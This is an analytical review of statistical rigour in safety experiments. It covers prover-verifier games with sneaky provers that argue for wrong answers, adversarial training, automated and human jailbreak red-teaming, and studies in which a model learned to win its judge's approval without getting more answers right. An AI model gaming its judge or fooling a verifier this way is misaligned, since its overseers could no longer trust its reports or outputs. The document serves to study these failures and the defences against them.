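Training worked poorly when the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute or was as large as the prover. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that these limits on the verifier's relative size are real, but they could not rule out that badly chosen hyperparameters caused the poor results.

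A second test measured how well each round's verifier could pick a correct solution from a set in which half were correct. Verifiers from later rounds did better. However, each verifier judged solutions from its own round's prover, so the gain could come from either better checking or clearer solutions.

In the main human study, 75 people made 15,983 judgements, with at most 45 seconds to judge each solution. OpenAI reports that the participants made nearly twice as many errors on solutions from a prover trained only for correctness as on less optimised ones. By the last round, people could judge the helpful prover's solutions as accurately as the starting model's, although the helpful prover solved many more problems.

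If the judgements were spread evenly over about eight versions of the prover, each version received about 2,000. Human accuracy on each would then have a standard error of roughly one percentage point, ignoring differences between people. This is precise enough to compare these particular models, but Kirchner and colleagues do not state how many independent training runs they made per condition or what kind of interval they used.

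The time limit probably exaggerated the difference. The prover trained only for correctness had learned to solve each problem in several ways within one answer, which made its answers too long to read carefully in 45 seconds. The team also excluded problems on which a prover's sampled solutions were all correct or all incorrect. A more accurate prover would have lost more of its easy problems, leaving people with harder ones to judge. But the correctness-only prover's later solutions were also largely unintelligible, so the study design doesn't fully explain the loss of legibility.

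The claim that people found sneaky solutions harder to judge in later rounds has much weaker support. It comes from a pilot with ten people, who saw the rounds in order over about a month. Their accuracy fell, but fatigue could have caused that. The main study randomised the order but did not include sneaky solutions.

### What legibility cost

The helpful prover reached about 60% accuracy on school maths problems, compared with about 80% for the prover trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this gap a legibility tax. OpenAI says the helpful prover improved half as much as the correctness-only prover, which implies that the starting model scored about 40%.

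The size of the loss depends on when training stops. An earlier version of the correctness-only prover would have been less accurate but easier to read, and the team knew of no principled way to choose between versions. The helpful prover's accuracy also fell towards the end of each round, possibly because it shared its weights with the sneaky prover.

Kirchner and colleagues say another reason their estimate may be too pessimistic is that the prover had to work out the answer in the same text that the verifier read. Rough working helps a model solve a problem but can make a solution harder to follow, so they suggest using a second model to write the explanation.

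In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee used a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 verifier. They trained a solver only for correctness, then trained a translator to rewrite its solutions and a sneaky translator to argue for wrong answers. They also trained an ordinary prover for comparison.

| Model | Accuracy on 1,024 problems (%) |
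|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.6 |
| Ordinary prover-verifier training | 22.3 |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0 |
| Solver with translator | 56.9 |

The 35-point gap between the solver and the ordinary prover is too large to come from the choice of test questions, which would account for about four points either way. Kim and Lee do not report the number of training runs or any intervals, so the variation between runs is unknown.

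The translator's accuracy is less impressive than it looks because its prompt included the solver's final answer and told it to finish with that answer, which it did 99.8% of the time. The method is meant to make solutions easier to check, but Kim and Lee did not test with people whether it does.

One of their examples gives reason for doubt. A library lends 42 books one day and three times as many the next, and the task is to find the total. In the last round, the honest translator calculates 126 for the second day, then answers 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator follows the same two steps but answers 126. The honest solution has become shorter, but it leaves out the step a reader would need to tell the two solutions apart.

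### A cost that may belong to the setup

Kim and Lee suggest that the ordinary prover may have lost accuracy partly because it had no chance to reason before writing its proof. Their own method made two changes at once, separating the reward for correctness from the reward for being checkable and giving the system a place hidden from the verifier to work out the answer.

Training a single prover to reason privately and then write a proof, with the ordinary combined reward, would distinguish between these explanations. If it scored close to 57%, most of the loss in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* would come from the missing reasoning step. If it stayed near 22%, the combined reward would be the more likely cause. Until someone runs this test, the 20-point loss from 2024 is a poor guide to how much legibility training would hurt models that reason before they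 answer, like the debaters in the Gemini experiment.

The ordinary prover in this study is also a partial reproduction of the original work. Kim and Lee list six changes, including different models, a different learning algorithm and giving the sneaky prover the right answer. They stopped after four rounds because the sneaky prover could no longer match the helpful prover's score. As in the original, the helpful prover's accuracy declined after some training and ended well below that of a model trained only for correctness. But the helpful prover achieved only 27% of the improvement that the correctness-only model did, compared with about half in the original. A limited search found no closer replication by an outside team and no repeat of the human study.

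## Adversarial training against attacks

Kirchner and colleagues judged a verifier by how much training a sneaky prover needed to fool it. Adversarial training similarly searches for failures in ordinary models, such as image classifiers and chat assistants, and trains the models on the failures it finds. A robustness score therefore depends on both the model and how well the experimenter searched.

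### An attack inside the training loop

In ordinary training, a classifier f with weights θ sees a picture x with the correct label y, and training reduces the loss ℓ, which is large when the prediction is bad. Adversarial training lets an attacker alter the picture first. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, write the problem as

min over θ of Σᵢ [ max over δ in Δ of ℓ(f(xᵢ + δ; θ), yᵢ) ].

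Here δ is the alteration and Δ is the set of alterations the attacker may make. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, researchers often let the attacker change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Changes this small don't affect what the photograph shows, so the original label remains correct.

The inner maximum is too hard to compute exactly for a large network, so researchers approximate it. Projected gradient descent (PGD) starts from a random alteration and moves every colour value a small step in the direction that raises the loss. It then trims any change that exceeds the limit, and repeats both steps about ten times. The outer step adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered picture, and the next attack targets the updated network.

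### Why a robustness score is an upper limit

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier still gets right under attack. A better attack might succeed on images where the tested one failed, so the measured figure is an upper bound on accuracy against the worst allowed alteration. If the tested attack is weak, the figure can be far too high.

Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, tested the same networks with ten-step PGD and with AutoAttack, a stronger combination of four attacks. One trick they examined stops the attack early during training, so the network learns from milder alterations.

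| Accuracy (%) | Unaltered pictures | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attack during training | 82.5 | 53.6 | 48.5 |
| Attack cut short during training | 86.6 | 53.2 | 46.0 |

The trick raises accuracy on unaltered pictures by four points. It barely reduces robustness as measured by PGD, but reduces it by 2.5 points as measured by AutoAttack. AutoAttack's figures are also only upper limits on robustness, and later, stronger evaluations have shown that many defences were less robust than they seemed when their developers published them.

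### Early stopping and the newer methods

By 2020, researchers had proposed many improvements on basic PGD training. Rice and colleagues found they could match nearly all the gains by stopping basic PGD training early. On CIFAR-10, the network's test error under attack fell to 43.2% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, then climbed to 51.4% by the end of training. The error on the training images kept falling, so the network was overfitting.

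TRADES, a leading newer method that balances accuracy on ordinary and altered images, had a published error of 43.4%, but its developers had stopped training early. When Rice and colleagues trained it to the end, its error rose to 50.6%. Comparing the published TRADES figure with the basic method's final score therefore repeated the mismatch that had made CURL look better than DER on Atari. The basic method had an error of 42.3% when stopped at its best point, using the same network and attack as in the TRADES paper.

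Rice and colleagues chose that point using the test set, which favours the basic method. To check how much this mattered, they trained a smaller network and used 1,000 held-out training images to decide when to stop. Stopping there gave a test error of 46.9%, against 46.7% at the best point on the test set, so the bias was small in that case.

The reported spreads come from the last five passes through the data in a single run, so they do not measure variation between seeds. The evidence of overfitting is still convincing, because overfitting appeared on four datasets and under two definitions of how much an attacker may alter an image. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, error under attack rose from 62.7% to 85.5% with further training. The basic method's lead of about one point over TRADES is much less certain.

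### A weight-decay setting that reverses a ranking

Pang and colleagues compared the settings used in 21 versions of adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Weight decay, which shrinks a network's weights slightly at every update, was set to 0.0001 in four versions, 0.0002 in nine and 0.0005 in eight. Batch sizes ranged from 32 to 256, and training lengths from 30 to 300 passes through the data.

Raising weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.0005 increased the basic method's accuracy from 49.5% to 56.6% under PGD, and from 46.4% to 52.2% under AutoAttack. Accuracy on unaltered images rose only from 85.9% to 86.1%, so testing only on those images would not show that the setting mattered. As with the code-level choices behind PPO's lead over TRPO, a setting few readers would notice had a larger effect than many of the methods being compared.

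Rice and colleagues used 0.0005 for the basic method, while the original TRADES code used 0.0002. The figures from Pang and colleagues allow a comparison at equal settings.

| AutoAttack accuracy (%) | Basic method | TRADES | TRADES's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay of 0.0002 | 48.7 | 50.9 | +2.2 |
| Weight decay of 0.0005 | 52.2 | 53.8 | +1.6 |

TRADES leads the basic method by about two points when both use the same value. If the basic method gets 0.0005 and TRADES gets 0.0002, the basic method leads by 1.3 points, and if the values are swapped, TRADES leads by 5.1. Early stopping explains much of the apparent progress since the basic method, but TRADES probably does add something.

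Pang and colleagues report one number for each setting and no variation between runs, so part of a two-point lead could be due to chance. The effect of weight decay is larger and also appeared on a bigger network and with TRADES. With two faster training methods, raising weight decay from 0.0002 to 0.0005 added only 1.1 and 1.4 points under AutoAttack.

### People as the attackers

Language makes both the search for attacks and the scoring harder, because an attacker can write anything and someone has to decide whether each new text counts as a failure. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, Ziegler and colleagues paid contractors to search for failures and score them for a classifier that detects injuries in stories.

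The researchers trained four classifiers, adding one more kind of attack to the training data each time. They removed an ordinary excerpt for each attack they added, so every classifier trained on 166,210 labelled story excerpts. Any improvement therefore came from the kind of data, not the amount. The researchers then timed how long contractors took to find new failures.

| Average minutes to find a failure (95% interval) | Original classifier | After all adversarial training |
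|---|---|---|
| Without the software tool | 20 (16 to 24) | 44 (31 to 67) |
| With the tool | 13 (12 to 14) | 26 (24 to 29) |

Without the tool, the time contractors needed to fool the classifier rose by a factor of 2.2, with an interval from 1.5 to 3.5. This is good evidence that the final classifier was harder for these contractors to fool. The intervals do not cover variation between training runs, and the measure also depends on the attackers' skill. Contractors mostly found borderline cases, but members of the research team used the same tool with different tactics and found failures involving direct injury.

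Random testing could not distinguish the classifiers. Of 100,033 new excerpts, 2,447 contained an injury, and each classifier missed two or three of them. For two misses, the 95% interval for the miss rate runs from about 0.01% to 0.3%. Detecting a halving of such a rate with 80% power would take roughly 60,000 injurious excerpts per classifier if each were tested on a separate sample. At the same frequency of injuries, that means labelling about 2.5 million excerpts per classifier. Deliberate attacks find failures with far less effort, but they don't measure how often failures would occur in ordinary use.

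### Attackers and defenders that learn together

Recent projects replace the human attacker with a language model that learns during training. In Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, one model plays both roles. It rewrites a harmful or harmless request as the attacker, then answers the rewritten request as the defender. The defender earns reward for avoiding harmful content, refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The attacker's game reward is the reverse. Without the harmless requests, the defender could win by refusing everything.

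Liu and colleagues prove that if this game reaches an equilibrium, the defender gives a safe answer to every prompt. If one prompt still produced an unsafe answer, the attacker would always use it, and the defender would do better by refusing everything. The proof does not show that training reaches an equilibrium, and "safe" means safe according to the reward model. The practical version of the game also forbids refusing harmless requests. Since the defender cannot refuse everything in that version, the proof would need a defender that already handles every prompt correctly.

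Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, reject both the shared model and the zero-sum reward. They argue that a model that can write attacks when asked is already unsafe as a defender. An attacker rewarded only for making the defender do badly can also win by provoking gibberish. They instead reward the attacker when the defender complies with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one.

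Results from Liu and colleagues partly support the worry about sharing a model. Their Llama-based attacker refused to write 25% of its attacks, while their Qwen-based attackers refused at most 0.11%. The search for attacks was therefore weaker with Llama, even though the training recipe was the same.

In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) train an attacker and a defender as separate models, freezing each while the other learns. They use GRPO, which Paulus and colleagues had found unstable for this purpose, but first train the attacker alone so that the defender doesn't dominate. The attacks became less varied during training, and two published remedies did not help. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that the loss of variety may leave the defender weak against unfamiliar attacks. Liu and colleagues, who used a different algorithm, report that their attacks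 stayed varied, with no tactic making up more than 30% of a sample.

A newer method, *AgentSafeEvo* (2026), trains an attacker and an AI agent on the same interactions. It gives more weight to tasks where the agent's attempts earn different rewards.

### Results on fixed and adaptive tests

Liu and colleagues trained five small open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The table covers all but one, a Llama model that had been modified before the experiment to stop it from refusing requests.

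| Before → after training (%) | WildJailbreak attacks that succeed | HarmBench attacks that succeed | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 86.4 → 48.9 | 27.8 → 16.1 | 99.2 → 97.9 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 74.2 → 37.2 | 13.1 → 6.4 | 99.2 → 96.9 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 67.5 → 21.4 | 25.9 → 14.4 | 98.4 → 93.6 |
| Llama with refusals removed | 99.1 → 24.0 | 65.4 → 22.1 | 99.2 → 80.6 |

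These are large improvements, but the attacks were fixed in advance. The HarmBench set contains 1,500 attacks that its creators generated against 22 other models, so none was adapted to the new defender. The requests that the attacker rewrote during training also came from WildJailbreak, although the test used a separate part of that dataset.

The team also ran three programs that search for new attacks. The most successful, X-Teaming, holds a conversation over several turns and adjusts to the replies. The team gave it 50 harmful requests to try.

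| Requests on which X-Teaming succeeded | Before training | After training | Reduction in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 3 billion parameters | 44 of 50 | 31 of 50 | 26 (10 to 42) |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 44 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 8 (−6 to 22) |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 38 of 50 | 33 of 50 | 10 (−8 to 28) |

Liu and colleagues do not report intervals for these results. The intervals above treat the tests before and after training as independent, and comparing results request by request might narrow them. Even so, 50 requests are too few to establish that the two larger models improved. The 7-billion-parameter model looks much less safe here than on the fixed tests, because X-Teaming still succeeded on 80% of the requests.

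### Variation between runs

The main results table omits uncertainty intervals and the number of runs. Elsewhere, Liu and colleagues report averages over three runs for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and a spread over eight "checkpoints" for what appears to be the Llama model without refusals. Checkpoints usually come from one run, but two of these eight were both from about step 200 and behaved differently, so at least those two must come from separate runs.

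Across the eight, WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 24.0% of the time, with a spread of 8.1 points. The paper doesn't define the spread. If it is a standard deviation, the attack success rate varied far more than accuracy did in most of the maths and programming experiments, where the standard deviation was a point or less. Two runs of the same method would then typically differ by around ten points, so a ten-point difference between two training methods, with one run each, would be weak evidence that either is better. The fall from 99.1% to 24.0% is much too large to come from variation between runs.

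### When the training judge also grades the test

In the image experiments, the label shows whether an attack succeeded. With language, a grader has to decide, and training can teach the defender to exploit the grader's mistakes, which is called judge hacking. In a hypothetical example, a model gives harmful answers to 50% of attacks and the grader catches 90% of those answers, so the measured rate is 45%. Training lowers the true rate to 40%, but it also changes the answers so that the grader catches only half of the harmful ones, and the measured rate falls to 20%. A safety test would then show a drop of 25 percentage points when the true drop was 10.

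Liu and colleagues used the WildGuard classifier both as the training judge and as the grader on some tests, so they also checked their results with other judges and graders. When they trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with a different judge, Qwen3Guard, and graded it with WildGuard, the attack success rate on WildJailbreak still fell from 86.4% to 44.1%. A separate HarmBench classifier graded two of the adaptive attacks, and GPT-4o graded X-Teaming. Attack success fell in all these tests, which makes it unlikely that the gains come entirely from exploiting WildGuard.

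Their third argument, based on improvements on tests with predefined labels, is weaker. Those labels identify which prompts are harmful, but a classifier apparently still had to decide whether the model's reply was a refusal. Bullwinkel and colleagues separate training from evaluation more cleanly, using GPT-4.1 as the training judge and each benchmark's recommended classifier as the grader. Different graders can still make the same mistakes, so it would also help to have people judge a sample of the replies.

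### More seeds do not strengthen a weak test

Suppose the true worst-case accuracy of training run s is Tₛ, and the attack misses failures on a further share bₛ of the test. If the grading is correct, the measured accuracy is

Mₛ = Tₛ + bₛ, where bₛ is never negative.

Averaging over more runs makes the average of Mₛ more precise but does not remove the average of bₛ. In Pang and colleagues' first experiment, the standard network scored 53.6% under PGD and 48.5% under AutoAttack. If the run-to-run standard deviation were half a point, 100 runs tested with PGD would give an interval of about 53.5% to 53.7%, which is about five points too high.

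The error in measured accuracy does not always cancel when two networks are compared. PGD overstated the standard network's accuracy under attack by at least 5.1 points, and that of the network trained with shortened attacks by at least 7.2. Running more seeds would only have made researchers more confident that shortening the attacks barely reduced robustness.

Repeating an attack on the same model raises the measured attack success rate if the experimenter counts the attack as successful when any attempt works. If each independent attempt on a request has a 10% chance of success, there is about a 65% chance that at least one of ten attempts will succeed. An attack success rate is therefore hard to interpret without the number of attempts. X-Teaming, for example, had ten attack plans for each request.

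## Self-play and multi-agent training

When an attacker and a defender, or a proposer and its critic, train together, each one's task changes as the other learns. In the simplest approach, each agent treats the others as part of its environment. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) explain in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* that this environment is non-stationary, meaning it keeps changing, so many algorithms are no longer guaranteed to settle on a solution. Agents can also become too specialised to the partners or opponents they trained with.

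### Two learners playing matching pennies

In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match; otherwise the second wins. Let x be the first player's probability of heads minus its probability of tails, and let y be the same for the second. The first player's average payoff is xy and the second's is −xy. The only equilibrium is x = y = 0, where both players choose heads or tails with equal probability.

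Suppose both players learn by gradient updates with step size η. Each changes its strategy in the direction that raises its own payoff:

x ← x + ηy, y ← y − ηx.

Squaring and adding the two new values shows that x² + y² grows by a factor of 1 + η² at every update. The players therefore circle the equilibrium and drift away from it, however small the step. *Probabilistic Recursive Reasoning for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses the same payoffs as an example of a very simple game that agents can't solve if their policies don't account for each other.

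In the table, the first player starts by choosing heads 60% of the time and the second 50%. The step size times the number of updates is 8 in every row, so the total amount of learning is the same.

| Step size | Updates | First player's heads | Second player's heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 800 | 48% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 80 | 48% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 16 | 75% | 0% |

With the largest step, the second player ends up always choosing tails. A smaller step gives less drift for the same amount of learning, which may be one reason Kenton and colleagues needed a lower learning rate to keep two-player training stable.

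The drift also depends on the order of the updates. It disappears if the second player responds to the first player's new strategy instead of its old one. Even with a step size of 0.5, both players then choose heads between 39% and 61% of the time forever. A paper could easily leave out which order its program used.

This example is deterministic, but real training estimates each update from random samples, so two runs with different seeds can also be at different points in the cycle when training stops.

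### What a steady win rate can hide

With a step size of 0.01, the first player's win rate stays between 48.9% and 51.1% for all 800 updates, although neither strategy settles. Two chess programs that improve at the same speed would also keep winning about half their games against each other. A steady win rate is therefore consistent with progress, cycling or no learning.

Cross-play helps distinguish these cases by testing agents against opponents from other checkpoints or training runs. With a step size of 0.1, the second player's strategy after 16 updates wins 52% of games against the first player's original strategy, but its strategy after 47 updates wins only 47%. A steadily improving player would not usually get worse against an old opponent. When Kenton and colleagues compared debaters from different stages of training, later versions eventually stopped beating earlier ones, which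 is consistent with either cycling or a plateau.

### Several equilibria and partners from other runs

Some games have more than one equilibrium. Suppose two agents earn a reward only if both keep left or both keep right. Half of the training runs may settle on left and half on right, with every agent scoring perfectly with the partner it trained with. The score then has zero standard deviation across runs, but an agent from one run fails with partners from about half of the others. In *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (2025), agents formed conventions like this in a prediction game, sticking to specific patterns of actions.

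Lanctot and colleagues measured the problem by repeating the same training with different seeds and mixing agents from different runs. If D is the average reward for agents from the same run and O is the average for agents from different runs, the share of reward lost is (D − O)/D. Agents lost 34.2% of their reward in one level of a laser-tag game and essentially none in a game that needed no coordination.

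Cross-play, which pairs agents from different training runs, does not remove the need for more runs. Five runs of a two-player game give 20 mixed pairings, but these are not 20 independent results because each agent appears in four of them. In debate training, pairing a proposer with critics from other runs would test whether it had learned to answer criticism in general or only to respond to its own critic's habits.

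### Tuning and the StarCraft rankings

Studies of cooperating agents, like the control-task studies, found that tuning had large effects. The most popular benchmark was the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, in which a team of learning agents fights computer-controlled units on one of 23 maps. QMIX, a widely used algorithm, scores each agent's possible actions and combines the scores into a prediction for the whole team. It requires that raising one agent's score never lowers the team prediction. Papers on several later algorithms that relaxed this requirement reported better results than QMIX's.

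Hu, Harding and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Implementation Tricks and Monotonicity Constraint in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found that the newer algorithms, which relax QMIX's monotonicity constraint, also differed from QMIX in code-level choices. Tuning QMIX separately for each map, while keeping the constraint, raised its win rate from 0% to 100% on one of the hardest maps and from 3% to 93% on another. They then searched for one group of settings for each algorithm to use across maps. With these settings, QMIX averaged 94.9%, compared with 92.5% for QPLEX and 90.5% for WQMIX, two of the newer algorithms.

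Tuning therefore seems to explain all of the published advantage of these two algorithms on this benchmark, compared with at least half of PPO's advantage over TRPO on the control tasks. It is less clear that QMIX is better, because Hu and colleagues ran each experiment five times but give no spread for these averages, and they used QMIX's settings for WQMIX.

Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021) tested PPO on four cooperative benchmarks in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*. They ran equally large hyperparameter searches for PPO and its main competitors, and PPO matched or beat the specialised methods on most tasks. Both teams tested QMIX on the five hardest StarCraft maps.

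| Median win rate (%) | PPO, Yu and colleagues | QMIX, Yu and colleagues | QMIX, Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| corridor | 100.0 | 84.4 | 100 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 88.3 | 9.4 | 84 |
| 27m_vs_30m | 93.8 | 39.1 | 100 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 84.4 | 82.8 | 75 |
| MMM2 | 90.6 | 87.5 | 100 |
| Average | 91.4 | 60.6 | 91.8 |

In experiments by Yu and colleagues, PPO beats QMIX by 31 points on average, but the lead disappears if their QMIX results are replaced with those from Hu and colleagues. This comparison is rough, because Hu and colleagues warn that their version of StarCraft differs from the one in earlier work. Still, both teams tuned QMIX, and one got 9% on a map where the other got 84%. Searching equally hard for each method's best settings is fairer than not searching, but it doesn't guarantee good settings for every method.

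The medians also hide failed runs. On 3s5z_vs_3s6z, PPO's median over six seeds was 84.4%, with a standard deviation of 34 points. Five runs scoring about 85% and one scoring 0% would produce a spread of that size.

PPO was sensitive to how many times it reused each batch of experience and how many parts it split the batch into. On single-agent control tasks, researchers commonly make tens of passes through a batch and split it into 32 or 64 parts. On the hard StarCraft maps, 15 passes consistently gave poor results, while 5 or 10 worked well. Splitting the batch into four parts made PPO fail on every map in that test. Yu and colleagues suspect that smaller changes per update help because they keep each agent's task more stable for the others. Their experiments do not test this explanation directly, but the pennies game behaves the same way.

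### Seed counts in published work

*Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 75 papers on cooperating agents. A third of them gave no measure of uncertainty. Most used few training runs, and there was no clear standard for how many to use. The review recommends ten. Reported scores for the QMIX algorithm on a single map differed widely between papers, even when the game version, training length and other published details matched.

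They also showed that the choice of maps can change how two algorithms compare. In the original StarCraft data, with five runs on each of 14 maps, QMIX beat a simpler algorithm called VDN. On six of those maps, the two performed equally well and VDN learned faster. There are 3,003 ways to choose six maps from 14, so a team that chooses after seeing its results can easily find a favourable set, even if it runs more seeds.

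*How much can change in a year?* (Singh, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2023) added 29 papers from 2022 and found little improvement. The share of papers reporting the number of test games fell from 75% to 63%, but 29 papers are too few to establish a real decline.

In *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) found that hyperparameters mattered more than the choice among three algorithms in 9 of 18 tasks. Changing only the hyperparameters improved cooperation by 52.6% on average. They count 82,620 experiments, but they put each trained policy through 27 tests, so they probably did about 3,060 training runs.

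*An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025) did not tune its algorithms extensively and reported results from the best policy across seeds, which favours algorithms whose results vary widely between seeds. *Certifying cooperation* (2026) used a much better method, giving each of five algorithms the same tuning budget and using 4,500 training runs for the search.

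Two studies from October 2026 compared methods using one full training run of each. *MARL-BattleGrounds* (2026) searched for settings with several seeds, then continued one run per method to the full training length. For five of the six methods, it continued the strongest run from the search, which may have been strongest partly by luck. *TANDEM* (2026) trained all its methods with the same single seed, tested each policy in 100 new environments, and limits its conclusions to that seed. Sharing a seed doesn't give the methods equal luck, because their runs soon diverge.

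| Study | Training runs |
|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | 10, 6 or at least 3 seeds, depending on the benchmark |
| Hu and colleagues | 5 |
| *Certifying cooperation* | 4 for each combination of settings in the search |
| *MARL-BattleGrounds* | 3 for each combination in the search, 1 at full length |
| *TANDEM* | 1 |

### A 29% advantage that disappeared

Kim (2026), in *Does the Competitive Component of Adversarial Self-Play Improve Legal Reasoning?*, trained a language model to write legal arguments. In the competitive version, a frozen copy of the model, which Kim updated periodically, attacked each argument, and the model earned extra reward if its argument survived. A program checked the citations on both sides, so invented ones earned nothing. The control used the same setup and a similar amount of computation, but had no adversary or extra reward.

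| Test | Result for competitive training |
|---|---|
| Score kept after an attack, 18 cases | About 29% better than the control |
| Score kept after an attack, 29 cases | 0.051, against 0.058 for the control, with 28 cases tied |
| F1 on new cases, two pairs of seeds | 0.0042 and 0.0068 higher |
| Blinded comparison by an AI judge | 28 wins, 29 losses, 9 ties |
| Blinded comparison, stronger adversary | 32 wins, 32 losses, 2 ties |

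Kim calls the 29% advantage a small-sample artifact, but the extra cases can't be the whole explanation. In the larger set of 29 cases, 28 were ties and the other favoured the control. If that set included the original 18 cases, their scores must have changed, because the competitive model was no longer ahead on them. Kim may have changed the adversary or generated new arguments. The reversal isn't evidence that competition does harm either, since it depends on a single case.

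The blinded comparison is also compatible with a useful benefit. Excluding ties, the competitive model won 49% of the time, with a 95% interval of about 36% to 62%. If its true win rate were 60%, a test of this size would have about a one-in-four chance of detecting the advantage. The two F1 differences have the same sign, but that would happen half the time by chance. Treating each pair of runs as one observation, the interval for the average gain is about −0.011 to +0.022.

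The reward was also flawed because it measured overlap with the citations in a model answer, while a good opponent cites the law that supports the other side. The adversary's citations therefore rarely affected the reward, and the competitive training may have differed little from the control. Kim, the study's only author, describes it as underpowered and asks for at least five seeds and a second subject area. The study's null result agrees with Arcadia Alignment's similarly uncertain finding that optimising the critic added little.

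### More approval with the same accuracy

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found a much larger effect. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote answers to school maths problems, judged them without an answer key, and was trained to prefer the answers it had accepted over the ones it had rejected. Zhou calls this self-play, although the model had no opponent. After two rounds, the judge's approval rate on 1,319 test problems had risen from 71.6% to 93.8% (with a standard deviation of 1.6 points across three seeds), while accuracy had gone from 20.9% to 20.2%.

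Zhou repeated the experiment with four model sizes, using three seeds for each size and 128 test problems. The published table omits the approval rates before training, but readers can calculate an upper limit for them from its other figures by assuming that the judge accepted every correct answer.

| Model size | Approval before (%) | Approval after (%) | Accuracy before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
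| 1.7 billion parameters | At most 73 | 79 | 18.0 → 15.9 |
| 4 billion | At most 76 | 91 | 30.5 → 29.9 |
| 8 billion | At most 62 | 95 | 32.0 → 33.1 |
| 14 billion | At most 77 | 92 | 42.2 → 39.1 |

Approval rose at every size, and a control experiment shows that the judge's reward caused the rise. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, with the same data and algorithm, the gap between approval and accuracy barely changed, and accuracy rose by about three points.

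Accuracy was low partly because Zhou turned off the models' reasoning and told them to answer in a short format. With reasoning, the 4-billion-parameter model started at 84% accuracy on a related test, and the gap after training was only 8.6 points. The gap can't exceed the share of wrong answers, because approval can't exceed 100%. Zhou presents this rule as a falsifiable prediction, but no experiment could contradict it.

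The judge accepted 71.9% of wrong answers when the prompt only told it to solve the problem itself, but only 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the model's. However, this judge could already solve 93% of the problems. On programming tasks, the smallest judge did slightly worse with this method because its own solutions were mostly wrong. The method may therefore help least when the judge is much weaker than the model, which is the case scalable oversight is meant to address.

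### When three runs are enough

These two studies differ mainly in how large the effect is relative to the spread between runs. If s is the standard deviation of the measured change, the 95% interval extends about 9.0s on either side of the average with two runs, 2.5s with three and 1.2s with five. Zhou's 22-point rise is about 14 times the spread, so three runs give an interval of roughly 18 to 26 points. Kim's two gains in F1 averaged only about three times their spread. Even if that spread looks small, the gains are not convincing, because two runs can hardly measure it.

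A large effect in three runs can still mislead readers about how often it occurs. Zhou repeated the experiment with a Gemma model and five seeds. Approval rose by 16, 21 and 16 points in three runs, but fell by 5 points and 1 point in the other two. Accuracy hardly changed in any of the five. Each of the three rises was highly significant when Zhou compared answers within the run (p < 0.00001). When each run is treated as a single observation, the average rise was 9 points, with an interval from about −5 to 24.

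That average describes none of the five models well, because judge hacking either developed or did not. The rate of hacking is more useful. It occurred in three of the five runs, which gives a 95% interval for the rate of about 15% to 95%. If the true rate were 60%, a team that trained three models would see hacking in all three 22% of the time and in none 6% of the time.

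## Sample sizes, intervals and sensitivity reports for oversight experiments

Three runs were enough to establish a 22-point rise in a judge's approval, but they are rarely enough to establish the two-point gains in accuracy that researchers look for in debate experiments. Before training anything, a team can work out how many runs it needs by deciding what size of gain would matter and roughly estimating the run-to-run standard deviation.

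### How many runs to train

Suppose a team trains n models with each of two methods, and the final scores within each method have a standard deviation of σ. Each average then has a variance of σ²/n, so the difference between the averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). A two-sided test at significance level α detects a gain when the measured difference exceeds z(α/2) standard errors. For this to happen with probability 1 − β, the true gain Δ must be a further z(β) standard errors above that threshold:

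Δ = (z(α/2) + z(β)) σ√(2/n).

Solving for n gives the number of runs per method:

n = 2(z(α/2) + z(β))² σ²/Δ².

At the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, z(α/2) is 1.96 and z(β) is 0.84, so the required number of runs, n, is about 15.7σ²/Δ². Detecting a gain Δ half as large therefore takes four times as many runs.

| Run-to-run standard deviation, in points | True gain, in points | Runs per method, by the formula | Runs per method, for a t-test | Cost of both methods |
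|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.0 | 3 | $1,500 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.4 | 2 | $1,000 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.2 | 2 | $1,000 |
| 1 | 2 | 3.9 | 6 | $3,000 |
| 1 | 3 | 1.7 | 4 | $2,000 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.6 | 3 | $1,500 |
| 5 | 2 | 98 | 100 | $50,000 |
| 5 | 3 | 44 | 45 | $22,500 |
| 5 | 5 | 16 | 17 | $8,500 |

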